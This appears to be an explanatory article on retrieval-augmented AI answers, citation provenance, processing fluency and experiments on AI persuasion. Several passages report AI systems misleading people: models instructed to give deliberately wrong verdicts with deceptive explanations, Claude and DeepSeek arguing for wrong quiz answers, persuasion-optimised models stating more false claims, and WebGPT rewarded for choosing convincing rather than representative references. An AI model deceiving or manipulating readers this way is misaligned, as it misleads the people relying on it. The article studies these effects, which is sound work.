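# Fluent AI-generated text and misinformation: why answers with sources can still mislead

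## What is a grounded AI answer, and what is source provenance?

A grounded AI answer is text that a language model writes after a search system has fetched documents about the question. It usually links to some of those documents. The most familiar examples are Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries at the top of some search results. Chatbots also produce grounded answers when they search the web first. Engineers call this design retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Without retrieval, a model can draw only on its parametric memory, which is what it retained from training.

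Grounding is useful because a language model relying on that memory can state a falsehood ("hallucinate") as confidently as a fact. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) observed in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* that users must then either accept the claim blindly or verify it themselves. Documents and links give users something to check, but they don't change how easily the prose reads. Text that reads easily is called fluent. Psychologists call the feeling of ease processing fluency, and people partly take it as a sign of truth. A model can write up advice from a university and advice from a salesman with equal fluency.

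To tell the two apart, a reader needs source provenance, meaning which document a claim came from, who wrote that document, and when. In *Rethinking Search*, Metzler, Tay and colleagues (2021) wrote that language models work on sequences of words and fail to connect what they write with facts about documents, including provenance, authorship and authoritativeness. An answer from a model's memory alone has no provenance to show. When Łajewska and Balog (2026) showed readers such answers in *Trust Me on This*, the truthful explanation they attached was that the response "has no traceable origin".

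Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the intent behind it. Disinformation is content that someone spreads to deceive. Grounded answers can contain both. If the model misstates an accurate page, the result is misinformation, though nobody meant any harm. If a seller plants a page of false claims and the system retrieves it, the answer passes on disinformation, although the company that runs the system did not intend to deceive anyone.

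### One question, from search box to answer

Google's guide for website owners uses the example of someone who asks "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds". A model first generates several related searches, such as "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals", which run alongside the original. Google calls this query fan-out. The choice of searches limits which sources can turn up, even before any are retrieved. A page about soil acidity is unlikely to be found if none of the searches mentions soil.

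The searches then go to an index of the web, and a ranking system returns pages. The system has the most information about its sources at this stage: each page's address, title and site, and whatever quality signals the ranking uses. Anthropic's *Web search tool*, the documentation for developers building on Claude models, also lists the date of the site's last update as part of each result.

The system then selects passages, because whole pages are long and mostly irrelevant. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, the paper that gave RAG its name, cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words. One neural network turned each passage into a vector, a second did the same for the question, and the system kept the handful of passages whose vectors best matched the question's. The score measures how well a passage matches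 the question and has no separate term for reliability. Commercial systems use search engines that do try to rank for quality, but they handle the ranked results differently. Menick and colleagues passed documents to their model regardless of source. In 2026 versions of Anthropic's tool, Claude can write code that filters the results before the model processes them, according to a later edition of *Web search tool*. Each cut also removes context. A 100-word passage about a herbicide may well omit the line at the top of the page that names the manufacturer.

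The system then puts the remaining passages into a prompt with the question. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes an early OpenAI system of the same name that stored the page title, domain name and extract for every passage it quoted, and composed its answer from the question and those records. The records included an author's name or a date only if it appeared in the title or the extract.

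Then the model writes, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It does so with the passages in view and with its parametric memory still at work. The arithmetic of the 2020 system makes the mixture explicit. For a question x, an answer y and retrieved passages z, one version of it computes

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z), summed over the top k passages.

The first factor is the weight the retriever gives a passage. The second is the probability that the model would write this answer given that passage, which also depends on everything else the model learned in training. The answer's overall probability combines these contributions from all the passages. WebGPT, like many later systems, put all its extracts into a single prompt, so there are not even passage weights to inspect.

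Lewis and colleagues observed their system using a retrieved passage to begin a book title and the model's own memory to finish it. They had a version of the system that can weight the passages differently for each token, and they used it to write a quiz clue about Hemingway. As it began the title *The Sun Also Rises*, the weight moved to the passage that names the novel. After the first token of the title, the weights flattened out, as if the passages no longer mattered. The researchers then gave the opening of the title to a comparable model without retrieval, and it completed the title from memory.

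In another test, the system's answers depended heavily on the documents. The researchers asked it who held 82 world leadership positions that had changed hands between 2016 and 2018. It answered about 70% correctly using Wikipedia from the matching year, but only 12% or 4% using the wrong year's version, depending on the direction of the mismatch. The influence of retrieved pages evidently varies from sentence to sentence, and an outsider has trouble telling how much a given sentence relies on them. Nelson Liu, a Stanford researcher who audited early AI search engines, complained in Stanford HAI's *Generative Search Engines* (2023) that it was unclear how often the models relied on what they had retrieved.

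The system attaches citations while it writes the answer or afterwards. Google's developer documentation gives an example from its Gemini models. Along with an answer about the 2024 European football championship, the system returns the searches it ran, a list of sources (a link and a site name for each) and a map that links parts of the answer to sources by character position. The sentence that names Spain as the winner is linked to Al Jazeera. The next sentence is linked to both Al Jazeera and UEFA, and the record doesn't show which source supports which words. A Claude citation includes the source's address, its title and up to 150 characters of the cited text. Neither company's citations include an author field. Anthropic's search results include the date a page was last updated, but its citations do not.

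The person with the weedy lawn sees a few paragraphs of advice and some links. Anthropic requires developers to make citations visible and clickable. Google has been moving its links closer to the words they belong to. *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search* (Budaraju, 2026) announced a set of changes in May, which include more links beside the text they support and previews of the linked sites on desktop computers, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Adds More Links & Link Context To AI Search*. This helps readers see which page is cited for a claim, but they will usually still have to open the page to find out whether the herbicide advice comes from the firm that sells the herbicide or is ten years old.

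### True, supported, derived

People who say that an answer "has a source" may mean that the claim is true, that the cited page supports it by stating or implying it, or that the claim derives from the page because the page influenced the model to make it. Each can hold without the other two, as the lawn question shows.

Suppose the model writes from memory that a dandelion grows back from a piece of broken root, and the link leads to a page about mowing heights. The claim is true, but the page doesn't support it and wasn't its source. Now suppose the model writes, again from memory, that household vinegar kills weeds and spares the grass, and the system then finds a blog with the same tip. The blog fully supports the claim but wasn't its source, and the claim is false because vinegar also damages grass. Finally, suppose the system retrieves a page that warns against spraying a product on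 newly sown grass, and the model misstates the warning as a recommendation. The page is the source of the claim but doesn't support it, and the claim is false.

Each of these separations has occurred in real systems. In one test set, when no retrieved document contained the right answer, Lewis and colleagues' system still gave it 11.8% of the time. When asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish brings success, WebGPT replied that one can make a wish come true "by the power of thought". Nakano and colleagues reported this as a failure and attributed such cases to unreliable sources. They also found that the remaining errors in WebGPT's longer answers were typically mistakes in paraphrasing or combining material from pages it had read.

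Derivation is the hardest of the three to see from outside. GopherCite, the system that Menick and colleagues built at DeepMind, produces its claim first and the supporting quotation second. The probability of the whole output splits accordingly:

P(answer, evidence | question, documents) = P(answer | question, documents) × P(evidence | answer, question, documents).

The documents are part of the model's input when it writes the answer, so they may well have shaped it. But the model picks the quotation to fit an answer it has already written. Menick and colleagues said that their method does not try to guarantee that the evidence is the reason for the claim. Researchers reserve the term "citation faithfulness" for citations that both support the claim and influenced the model in making it.

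Even careful evaluations can conflate support with truth. GopherCite's raters judged whether the quotation supported the answer, but they were instructed to mark an answer as unsupported if they knew it was false. The resulting score therefore reflects both support and truth, and how much truth affects it depends on what the raters knew.

### The first systems and the first warnings

Lewis and colleagues, most of them at Facebook, proposed RAG because models that rely on memory hallucinate, are hard to update, and give little insight into where an output came from. Human judges compared 452 pairs of quiz clues and found the RAG version more factual in 42.7% of cases, against 7.1% for the same kind of model without retrieval. In the paper's impact statement, the researchers warned that Wikipedia, or any other source RAG might use, will probably never be entirely factual or free of bias. They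 also warned that people might use the system to produce "faked or misleading content" for the news or social media, though they thought this was less of a concern than with earlier text generators.

In 2021, Metzler and colleagues at Google Research proposed replacing the search index with a single model that would combine many documents into one answer and support each assertion with a reference, as a good Wikipedia article does. They argued that a ranked list of links puts a considerable burden on users, who would rather consult an expert. Language models at the time could not cite the documents they had learned from, so the proposal was a research agenda.

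WebGPT was closer to today's products. OpenAI trained its GPT-3 model to use a text-only browser, with commands to search, follow links, scroll and quote, using about 6,000 human demonstrations and 21,500 comparisons between answers. Judges preferred the best version's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time. Nakano and colleagues included references mainly to help the judges, because checking a claim against a quotation is much easier than researching it from scratch. They noted that WebGPT made fewer false statements than GPT-3, but that its answers also looked more authoritative, partly because of the citations, so people might rely on them too much. The training also rewarded the model for choosing references that judges would find convincing, even if those references didn't represent the evidence fairly.

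GopherCite followed in March 2022 and narrowed the citation to a verbatim quotation, with software that prevents the model from altering the quoted words. On a set of factual questions, raters judged 80% of its answers both plausible and supported. On a set that called for explanations, the figure was 67%. Menick and colleagues, who developed GopherCite, cautioned that "not all claims supported by evidence are true."

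The fullest objection to the Google proposals appeared in the same month, in *Situating Search* (Shah and Bender, 2022). Its main complaint would stand even if the machine made no mistakes. For example, a person threatened with eviction may ask who can help. The web offers state and local governments, religious and secular charities, and some predatory organisations. A list of results shows this range, so the person can learn what kinds of help exist and whom to be wary of. A single synthesised answer hides the range and sounds final.

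Their other example is a search for the phone number of a 24-hour advice nurse. In the United States, the right number depends on the caller's hospital or insurance plan, and many callers do not know this. Ordinary search results show the different providers' names in their web addresses, so the caller has a chance to notice. A synthesised answer may give only a number. The University of Washington's *Preserving context and user intent in the future of web search* (2022) reports that a friend of Bender's waited on hold for a long time to reach a nurse who could not help because the friend was on the wrong plan.

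Shah and Bender's claim that language models do no reasoning and only string plausible words together no longer fits later models. They also saw nothing in the proposed design that would reliably connect a sentence to its citation, a problem that verbatim quotations and sentence-level source maps partly solve. The point about range does not depend on either claim, because even an accurate summary with a working link makes the selection for the reader. Shah and Bender did not defend the existing list of links either, since it puts purveyors of misinformation beside credible sources. They wanted tools that help people tell sources apart.

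In March 2025, Google reported in *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) that more than a billion people were using AI Overviews. By July of that year the company's figure was above two billion, as Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) report in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*. They ran 55,393 trending searches from a location in the United States between 13 March and 21 April 2026, and an AI Overview appeared for 13.7% of them. The share was 64.7% for searches phrased as questions and 9.5% for the rest. Trending searches are not a sample of everything people type into Google, so the overall figure is a rough guide at best, but the gap between questions and other searches is too wide to be an accident of the sample. Google describes these answers as backed by "top web results", yet 29.8% of the domains the Overviews cited were missing from the first page of results for the same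 search.

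## Do readers believe a claim more because AI wrote it fluently?

People who read an AI answer without opening its links can judge it only by what they already know and by how it reads. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how ease of reading affects belief, beginning with repetition. In 1977 Hasher and colleagues had people rate the truth of forty statements, such as "Lithium is the lightest of all metals", and later mixed twenty of them with twenty new ones. People rated the repeated statements as more likely to be true. Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, explain that this happens even when people don't recognise the statement, because they process it more easily after having encountered it once and take that ease as a sign of truth.

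If ease is responsible, anything that makes a sentence easier to take in should make it more believable, even the colour of the letters. Reber and Schwarz (1999) tested this in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen, some in easily visible colours (blue or red) and others in less visible ones (green, yellow or light blue). The students judged the less visible statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the highly visible ones significantly more often. The effect was small, at 0.13 standard deviations, compared with 0.49 for repetition in Dechêne and colleagues' 2010 meta-analysis of 70 studies.

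Besides contrast, Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues (2021), in *Metacognitive experiences as information*, list legible fonts and handwriting, clear sound and familiar accents as things that make a message easy to process. Reber and Unkelbach add features of the language itself, such as rhyme, coherence and predictable words. In one experiment they describe, people were more inclined to believe that birds of a feather "flock together" than that they "flock conjointly". People also seem unable to tell one source of ease from another, so a well-worded sentence can feel familiar even if they have never seen it before.

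In a 1992 experiment, Begg and colleagues told participants that every statement from a male source was true and every statement from a female source was false, or the reverse. Participants later judged statements from the false source to be true more often than new statements. The statements had become familiar, but people could no longer recall which source they came from.

### When polish stops being evidence

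Reber and Unkelbach defend the habit of trusting ease. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a fluent statement is true is

p(true | fluent) = p(fluent | true) × p(true) / [p(fluent | true) × p(true) + p(fluent | false) × p(false)].

AI can make polished writing useless as a sign of truth, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 60% of the true texts on some subject used to be polished, and only 30% of the false ones. A reader who gives a text a 50% chance of being true, then sees that it is polished, should raise that estimate to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.15), or 67%. Now suppose that AI writes everything and polishes 90% of both the true and the false texts. The reader's estimate should then stay at 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.45), or 50%.

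The present is presumably somewhere in between. If AI writes half of the true texts and half of the false ones, 75% of the true texts and 60% of the false ones are polished, so polish should raise a reader's confidence that a text is true to 56%. A reader who keeps the old habit goes to 67%, eleven points too high. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the change in economic terms. Good prose used to take education and editing, so it was a costly signal of competence, and AI has made it almost free.

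Reber and Unkelbach assume that exposure makes true and false statements equally fluent. Under this assumption, the fluency terms cancel, and p(true | fluent) is simply p(true), the share of true statements among those a person has met. Fluency then adds no information, and trusting it works because most of what people hear is true. They also suggest reasons why true statements might be more fluent. One is that the pyramid of Cheops has one true height and countless false ones, so people should come across the true figure more often than any particular false one. Another is that true statements fit together, and coherent material is easier to process. A language model weakens this second reason because it can make an invented story fit together too.

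Readers can in principle unlearn the habit of treating easy-to-read statements as true. In a 2007 experiment, Unkelbach trained people on statements whose truth they knew, where all the easy-to-read statements were false and all the hard-to-read ones were true. Afterwards, they judged hard-to-read statements more likely to be true, and the reversal also appeared when repetition made statements easier to process. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016) found that the link between ease and truth was harder to reverse when people learned through repetition than through colour contrast.

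But that training told people which statements were false, and readers of AI text rarely get such feedback. They often don't even know that AI wrote the text. According to the review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), people on average do not reliably beat chance at telling AI content from human content, and they do worse with text than with images or voices. In *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, participants found the human text easier to read in only about 30% of pairs, yet they tended to assume that a person had written the easier text. Feedback only partly corrected this assumption.

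Zhang and colleagues asked 81 people to rate short academic summaries from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). Some summaries were accurate, and others were fabrications written in the same scholarly tone, with inventions such as a "Hua Dynasty" in the history of silk. When the summaries carried no label or other signal, the fabrications averaged 6.28 and the accurate text 5.78, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = .43). One participant reported judging by "how the text was worded and flowed".

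This is weaker evidence about fluency than it first appears. The accurate text without a signal was always about quantum computing, while the fabricated texts were about silk or matcha, so topic and truth varied together. The researchers had also screened out people with expertise in the topics, and non-experts are unlikely to spot a fictional dynasty even in clumsy prose. Every summary was polished, so there was no clumsy version for comparison. The experiment shows that these readers couldn't tell true from false by reading alone, but it doesn't show how much the polish added to their belief.

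### GPT-4o against lay writers

To isolate the effect of wording, researchers need to compare two texts that make the same case. The closest test is a series of four experiments in *Persuasive messages written by generative AI are easier to read, liked better*. The researchers compared persuasive messages by OpenAI's GPT-4o with messages by people who were not professional writers. They asked readers how easy each message was to read, how true it seemed and how much they liked it.

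Readers in the first two experiments found GPT-4o's messages easier to read, more truthful and more likeable than the human messages, even though the human messages were easier by objective measures. In the third experiment, the researchers matched the two sets of messages for objective reading ease and found the same pattern. But GPT-4o might have used the most typical arguments for a position, which would feel easy and seem true because readers had met them before. So in the fourth experiment the researchers matched the arguments as well as the reading ease, and readers still found the AI messages easier, more truthful and more likeable.

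The fourth experiment is the best reason to think that AI wording can raise belief by itself, but it doesn't establish that ease is the cause. Readers may find a message easier to read because they like it or agree with it, and the researchers say only that ease "could contribute" to persuasiveness. Two messages with the same arguments can also differ in their order, examples and tone. The experiment compared AI messages with those of lay writers, so a competent editor might remove much of the difference.

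A text can score as harder on standard readability formulas and still feel easier to read, because the formulas use the length of words and sentences. They don't measure whether a sentence follows from the one before it, or whether the next word is the one the reader expected. The GPT-4o researchers suggest that readers constantly predict how a text will continue and a language model generates text in a similar way, so its sentences may tend to go where the reader expects.

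*The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (2026) gives this some indirect support. Language models rewrote 496 human-written articles, and a model trained on eye-tracking data estimated how long each version would take to read. The rewrites were shorter and had slightly lower estimated reading times overall, but they took more time per word because the words were more demanding. The rewrites were also more predictable, which appeared to offset part of that extra time.

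Other studies have also found a mismatch between readability formulas and readers. In the debates analyzed in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, the human side wrote the easier text by the Flesch score, a common readability formula. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) reports an experiment in which authors rated scientific abstracts for readability. The AI abstracts averaged 73.0 and the human ones 67.9, a noticeable but not large difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation.

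### Different lies, different results

The experiments on false news are not entirely consistent with this. In *Comparing the willingness to share for human-generated vs. AI-generated fake news*, Bashardoust, Feuerriegel and Shrestha (2024) showed 988 Americans twenty false statements about COVID-19, ten written by people and ten by GPT-4. Participants didn't know that all were false or that AI had written any. They rated the human statements as accurate 49.6% of the time and the AI statements 36.3% of the time.

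The human and GPT-4 statements were similar in length but made different claims. The researchers took the human statements from fact-checking sites and an earlier study, so these were mostly falsehoods that had already attracted attention. Participants may have seen some of them before, and repetition raises belief. GPT-4 was told to write something incorrect about the disease, and it produced claims such as that the virus spreads only in cold weather or dry places. The result suggests that GPT-4 invented less convincing falsehoods in this setting, but it can't show how convincing the same falsehoods would have been in GPT-4's wording.

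Sharing followed a different pattern from belief. Participants were willing to share 11.9% of the AI statements and 11.6% of the human ones, a difference that chance could easily explain. Finding a statement accurate was only weakly correlated with being willing to share it (0.16). So even if fluent wording makes a false claim more believable, it doesn't necessarily make the claim spread much further.

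An earlier experiment by Spitale and colleagues, with 697 people and an older model, GPT-3, found the opposite. According to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, participants scored 0.92 at recognising false tweets by people and 0.89 at recognising false tweets by GPT-3. Bashardoust and colleagues think the format may explain the disagreement. Real tweets often contain grammatical mistakes, which readers can treat as a warning, whereas news usually has few mistakes whoever writes it. If they are right, fluency makes AI text more believable mainly when the human text it is compared with is poorly written. The gap of 0.03 is also small, and the review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* cautions against concluding from these short texts that AI is more persuasive on health topics in general.

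The 2026 study of AI debate answers compared a model's text with even rougher human text. Dolan (2026) reports in *Voters find AI-generated debate answers more authentic than real political speech* that Herbold and colleagues collected 520 audience questions from the BBC's *Question Time* and the answers 112 public figures gave. They had GPT-4 Turbo answer the same questions as the same person, using a short biography from Wikipedia. A representative sample of 948 British adults rated the imitations as more coherent, more relevant and more authentic than the real answers, even when they saw the two side by side.

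"Authentic" here means that the named person probably said it, so participants were using style to judge who the text came from, and on average they favoured the imitation. Some of the imitations also misrepresented the speaker. Participants thought the real and imitated answers carried different messages about half the time, and in a sample of those mismatches, the researchers found that about 26% gave the speaker an entirely different position. The comparison heavily favours the model, though, because the public figures were speaking live and under pressure, and politicians often avoid the question, while the model was told to answer it directly. A speechwriter with time to prepare might also have outscored the transcripts.

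Comparisons of persuasive messages make it less likely that AI outperforms only inexperienced writers. *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg and Ibrahim, 2026) compared GPT-4's messages with those of professional political consultants in a study of 4,955 participants. GPT-4's messages rivalled the consultants' and were more persuasive on some issues. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* reports that readers found propaganda written by the older GPT-3 at least as credible and well written as the original propaganda.

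Text that makes its writer seem better informed isn't always more persuasive, though. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* reports three experiments, with 4,829 participants in all, in which AI messages shifted opinions about as much as lay writers' messages did. In one of these experiments, 94.4% of those who read an AI message believed that a human had written it, and readers rated the supposed writers of AI messages as better informed than lay writers.

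Style and content probably both matter, and content seems able to outweigh style. When the arguments were matched, readers found GPT-4o's versions truer. When the falsehoods differed, readers believed the human-written ones more, and the difference was larger than in the tweet experiment. No experiment here compares fluent and clumsy versions of the same false claim while also varying whether a person or a model wrote them. *Dissecting the persuasiveness of AI writing in climate change articles* also starts from the observation that it is unclear which features make AI text persuasive.

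### Where easy text helps

Easy reading might also affect how carefully people treat what comes next. *Using a signal detection approach to understand the impacts of processing fluency* (2024) reports an experiment with 1,019 people. Some read an article about technology regulation written in either plain or pedantic language. Others had the easy task of listing two technology leaders or the harder task of listing eight. Everyone then judged twenty statements, twelve of them false.

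The easy tasks felt easier, as intended, but the researchers found no sign that this ease directly made people worse at telling true statements from false ones. People who found the task easy felt more competent in current affairs, and those who did judged slightly better, so the easy tasks indirectly improved accuracy, but only by 0.01 or 0.02 standard deviations. The researchers measured the feeling of competence after people had judged the statements, so the judging may have affected it. People who felt more competent were also more inclined to answer "true" in general.

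All participants saw the same twenty statements in the same wording, so the experiment tests whether a feeling of ease carries over from one task to the next. Its results do not rule out that a fluent falsehood is more believable than a clumsy one.

Fluency also helps people accept accurate text, including corrections of falsehoods. In *Communication Styles and Reader Preferences of LLM and Human Experts*, Zhou, Venkatachalam and colleagues (2025) had three language models write fact-checks of false COVID-19 claims that professional fact-checkers had already examined. The AI articles again scored as harder to read on the readability formulas, and they expressed less certainty and used less evidence than the professionals' articles. Ninety-nine readers, who did not know that AI had written any of the articles, then compared five pairs each. About 62% of the 495 responses favoured the AI article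 for clarity, and nearly as many favoured it for persuasiveness. Readers' reasons included its focus, neutral tone and professional look.

That helps when the fact-check is right. Given example articles to imitate, the models had a recall of about 94% when classifying the claims, so they still missed some. A mistaken verdict could have the same neutral tone and professional look as a correct one.

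AI can also make summaries of research easier to read. *From complexity to clarity* found that readers rated simplified GPT summaries clearer than the originals in the journal *PNAS* and reported understanding more. In a blinded trial, *ChatGPT-4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain-Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews*, assessors found ChatGPT's summaries of medical evidence more readable than the researchers' own. They considered about two-thirds of the AI summaries fit to accompany the reviews, compared with a third of the human ones. Requiring AI to write clumsily would remove whatever credibility fluency adds to false claims, but it would also lose these benefits.

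If fluent wording raises belief in true and false claims alike, its effect on readers depends largely on how often the writer is right, much as in Reber and Unkelbach's calculation. It also depends on what the writer has room to include. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that AI persuaded people substantially more in conversation than with a single 200-word message, and a conversation has room for many more facts.

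## Do more facts and explanations make AI falsehoods more persuasive?

The extra facts seem to be a large part of why AI persuades more in conversation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports three experiments that tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 adults in the UK. In most conditions, a model tried to persuade people of a position the researchers had chosen, and people rated their agreement out of 100 before and after. GPT-4o then picked out the models' 466,769 checkable claims, and a version of GPT-4o with web search scored each one for accuracy. Information density is the number of checkable claims in a message or conversation.

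Each model received one of eight instructions at random. One was only to be as persuasive as possible, and others described techniques such as telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values. The instruction to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the instruction only to be persuasive. Moral appeals did worse than that basic instruction. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The correlation was 0.76, but its uncertainty interval is very wide, from 0.05 to 0.99. When the researchers also included differences in model, training and personalisation, information density explained 44% of the variation in persuasion between conditions.

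Most of the claims were accurate, with 81% scoring above 50 on the 100-point accuracy scale. But asking for facts made some models less accurate. With the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when the model was instructed to supply facts, compared with 78% under the other instructions. The number of claims per conversation rose from fewer than 10 to more than 25. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. Two professional fact-checkers independently scored 198 of the messages, and their scores correlated at 0.84 with the automated ones, although all those messages came from an older version of GPT-4o.

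Training for persuasion can also reduce accuracy. When the researchers had open models choose the most persuasive of at least twelve candidate replies, persuasion rose by 2.3 points and the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 points. But training the same models to imitate conversations that had persuaded people made them 4.9 points more accurate and left their persuasiveness about the same.

The researchers also looked at the 500 conversations that a statistical model predicted would be the most persuasive. These averaged 22.1 claims, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, or about 6.6 false claims per conversation. The average condition had 5.6 claims, of which 16.0% were inaccurate, or about 0.9 false claims per conversation. (These counts are approximate because they multiply averages.) True claims also increased, from about 4.7 to 15.5. If the error rate had stayed at 16%, 22.1 claims would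 have included about 3.5 false ones, so a little under half of the increase in false claims came from the larger number of claims, and the rest from the higher error rate. Perhaps the error rate rose because a model that has to produce more than twenty facts runs out of those it can state accurately.

These models were set up to persuade, which ordinary search answers usually are not. The figures show what can happen when someone optimises a system for persuasion, but they are a poor guide to how often everyday answers are wrong.

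### By-product or cause

These conversations might persuade people because they contain false claims, since a model can invent a statistic that suits its argument better than any real one. To test this, the researchers told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information. It was 0.7 points less persuasive than when it was simply told to supply facts, a difference that chance could explain. The test is weaker than it sounds, because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points.

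The researchers also compared conditions across all three experiments and found that, when they held the total number of claims constant, conditions with more inaccurate claims were not significantly more persuasive. They concluded that inaccuracy is more likely a by-product of whatever makes the models persuasive than a cause of their persuasiveness.

If replacing a true claim with a false one makes no difference to persuasion, false claims persuade about as well as true ones. Assuming the claims themselves cause the shift in opinion, 6.6 false claims at 0.3 points each would move it by about 2 points.

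That assumption is hard to check with instructions alone, because a model told to supply facts may also write at greater length or in a different tone. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, addressed this by slowing the AI down. They had first matched AI against 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win cash bonuses, but AI still moved opinion 4.6 points further than they did. Its replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words.

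In the next experiment, the researchers limited the AI to about 51 words and 92 seconds per reply. They also coached 43 of the debaters, who could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Without the limits, the AI beat the coached debaters by 4.1 points. With them, the difference was zero, give or take about 1.7 points. The limits cut the AI's checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. People's ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell by nearly 12 points, almost twice as much as their ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation or how well the AI understood them.

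This is good evidence that the amount of information matters, but the number of claims doesn't explain everything. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by 54%, or about 1.6 per conversation, which implies an increase from roughly three to between four and five. The slowed-down AI made about twelve claims but was only as persuasive as the debaters, so the debaters' claims were apparently more persuasive on average. The limits also reduced the AI's words and speed, and the experiment can't separate these effects from that of making fewer claims.

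Some of the AI models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. The people they talked to mostly couldn't tell the difference. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. True and false claims were about equally associated with persuasion and with the feeling of having learned a lot. This supports the earlier finding that being false doesn't make a claim more persuasive, and it also suggests that people don't discount false claims.

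When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

### Reasons for a wrong answer

In most of those conversations, the model had not been told to deceive anyone. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested whether deliberately wrong verdicts are more persuasive when they come with an explanation. The researchers showed 1,192 Americans twenty statements each, either news headlines or trivia, and asked them to rate how true each one was from 1 to 5. An AI system then gave its verdict, and people could revise their rating. About half the participants saw only "true" or "false", while the rest also saw an explanation by GPT-3. About half of the verdicts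 were deliberately wrong.

One false headline claimed that Planned Parenthood, an American reproductive health organisation, had announced an event called "Abort-a-Palooza". The deceptive explanation said the headline was true and described a nationwide bus tour that would stop in Raleigh.

A wrong verdict without an explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points, or over 40% each, but most of the total effect came from the verdict alone.

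The paper's title also claims that deceptive explanations are more convincing than honest ones. The researchers based this on how far people moved their ratings, in either direction. Someone who already suspects that a headline is false has little room to move their rating when an honest explanation confirms that suspicion, and much more when a deceptive one contradicts it. Part of the difference may therefore reflect people's initial ratings. The researchers had not preregistered this comparison either.

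The materials also contain a mistake. The paper's example of a true trivia statement is "The black box in a plane is black", and its example of a deceptive explanation is that the box is bright orange, which makes it easier to see after a crash. Black boxes really are orange. This item doesn't affect the results above, which come from headlines, but it raises some doubt about how carefully the researchers checked the rest.

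Belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower when the deceptive explanation did not logically support its verdict than when it was logically valid. Higher scores on a test of reflective thinking did not reliably protect people. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline's topic were slightly more likely to believe a false headline after reading a deceptive explanation. GPT-3 is an old model, but Danry and colleagues filtered its output for coherent explanations, so these were probably better than its usual output.

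Participants in that experiment had nothing to gain by being right. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers to a ten-question quiz with two options per question. Some took the quiz alone, while others chatted with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money for steering them successfully. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or wrong answer. Quiz takers knew the advice might not be helpful.

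| | Correct answers with Claude | Correct answers with a human persuader |
|---|---|---|
| Persuader argued for the right answer | 82.4% | 78.0% |
| Persuader argued for the wrong answer | 55.1% | 62.4% |

People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. Claude raised accuracy more than the human persuaders did when arguing for right answers, and lowered it more when arguing for wrong ones. It also persuaded people more often than the humans did, by 10.3 points for wrong answers and 3.5 points for right ones. The gap may have been smaller for right answers because the human persuaders already persuaded people on 85% of those questions. DeepSeek v3, which the researchers tested later, also lowered accuracy by 17.5 points when it argued for wrong answers.

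Claude wrote about 70 words per question and the human persuaders wrote 14. But when the researchers analysed several features of the wording together, length no longer had a reliable effect. The use of words that express total certainty, such as "completely" and "totally", did predict agreement. The researchers counted words rather than factual claims, so their analysis doesn't directly contradict the evidence on information density. Certainty isn't a full explanation either, because DeepSeek used such words more often than Claude and was less persuasive overall.

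Quiz takers also became more wary of Claude. It began about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders in winning agreement and lost about a point of that lead with each question, mainly on questions where it argued for the wrong answer. After people had stayed at least 80% confident of the right answer despite Claude's arguments, they followed it 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. Liu and colleagues found no similar drop for human persuaders. The quiz had ten questions, some on familiar subjects, so people had several chances to notice when Claude was wrong, which someone who asks a chatbot a single question about an unfamiliar subject may not have.

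### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

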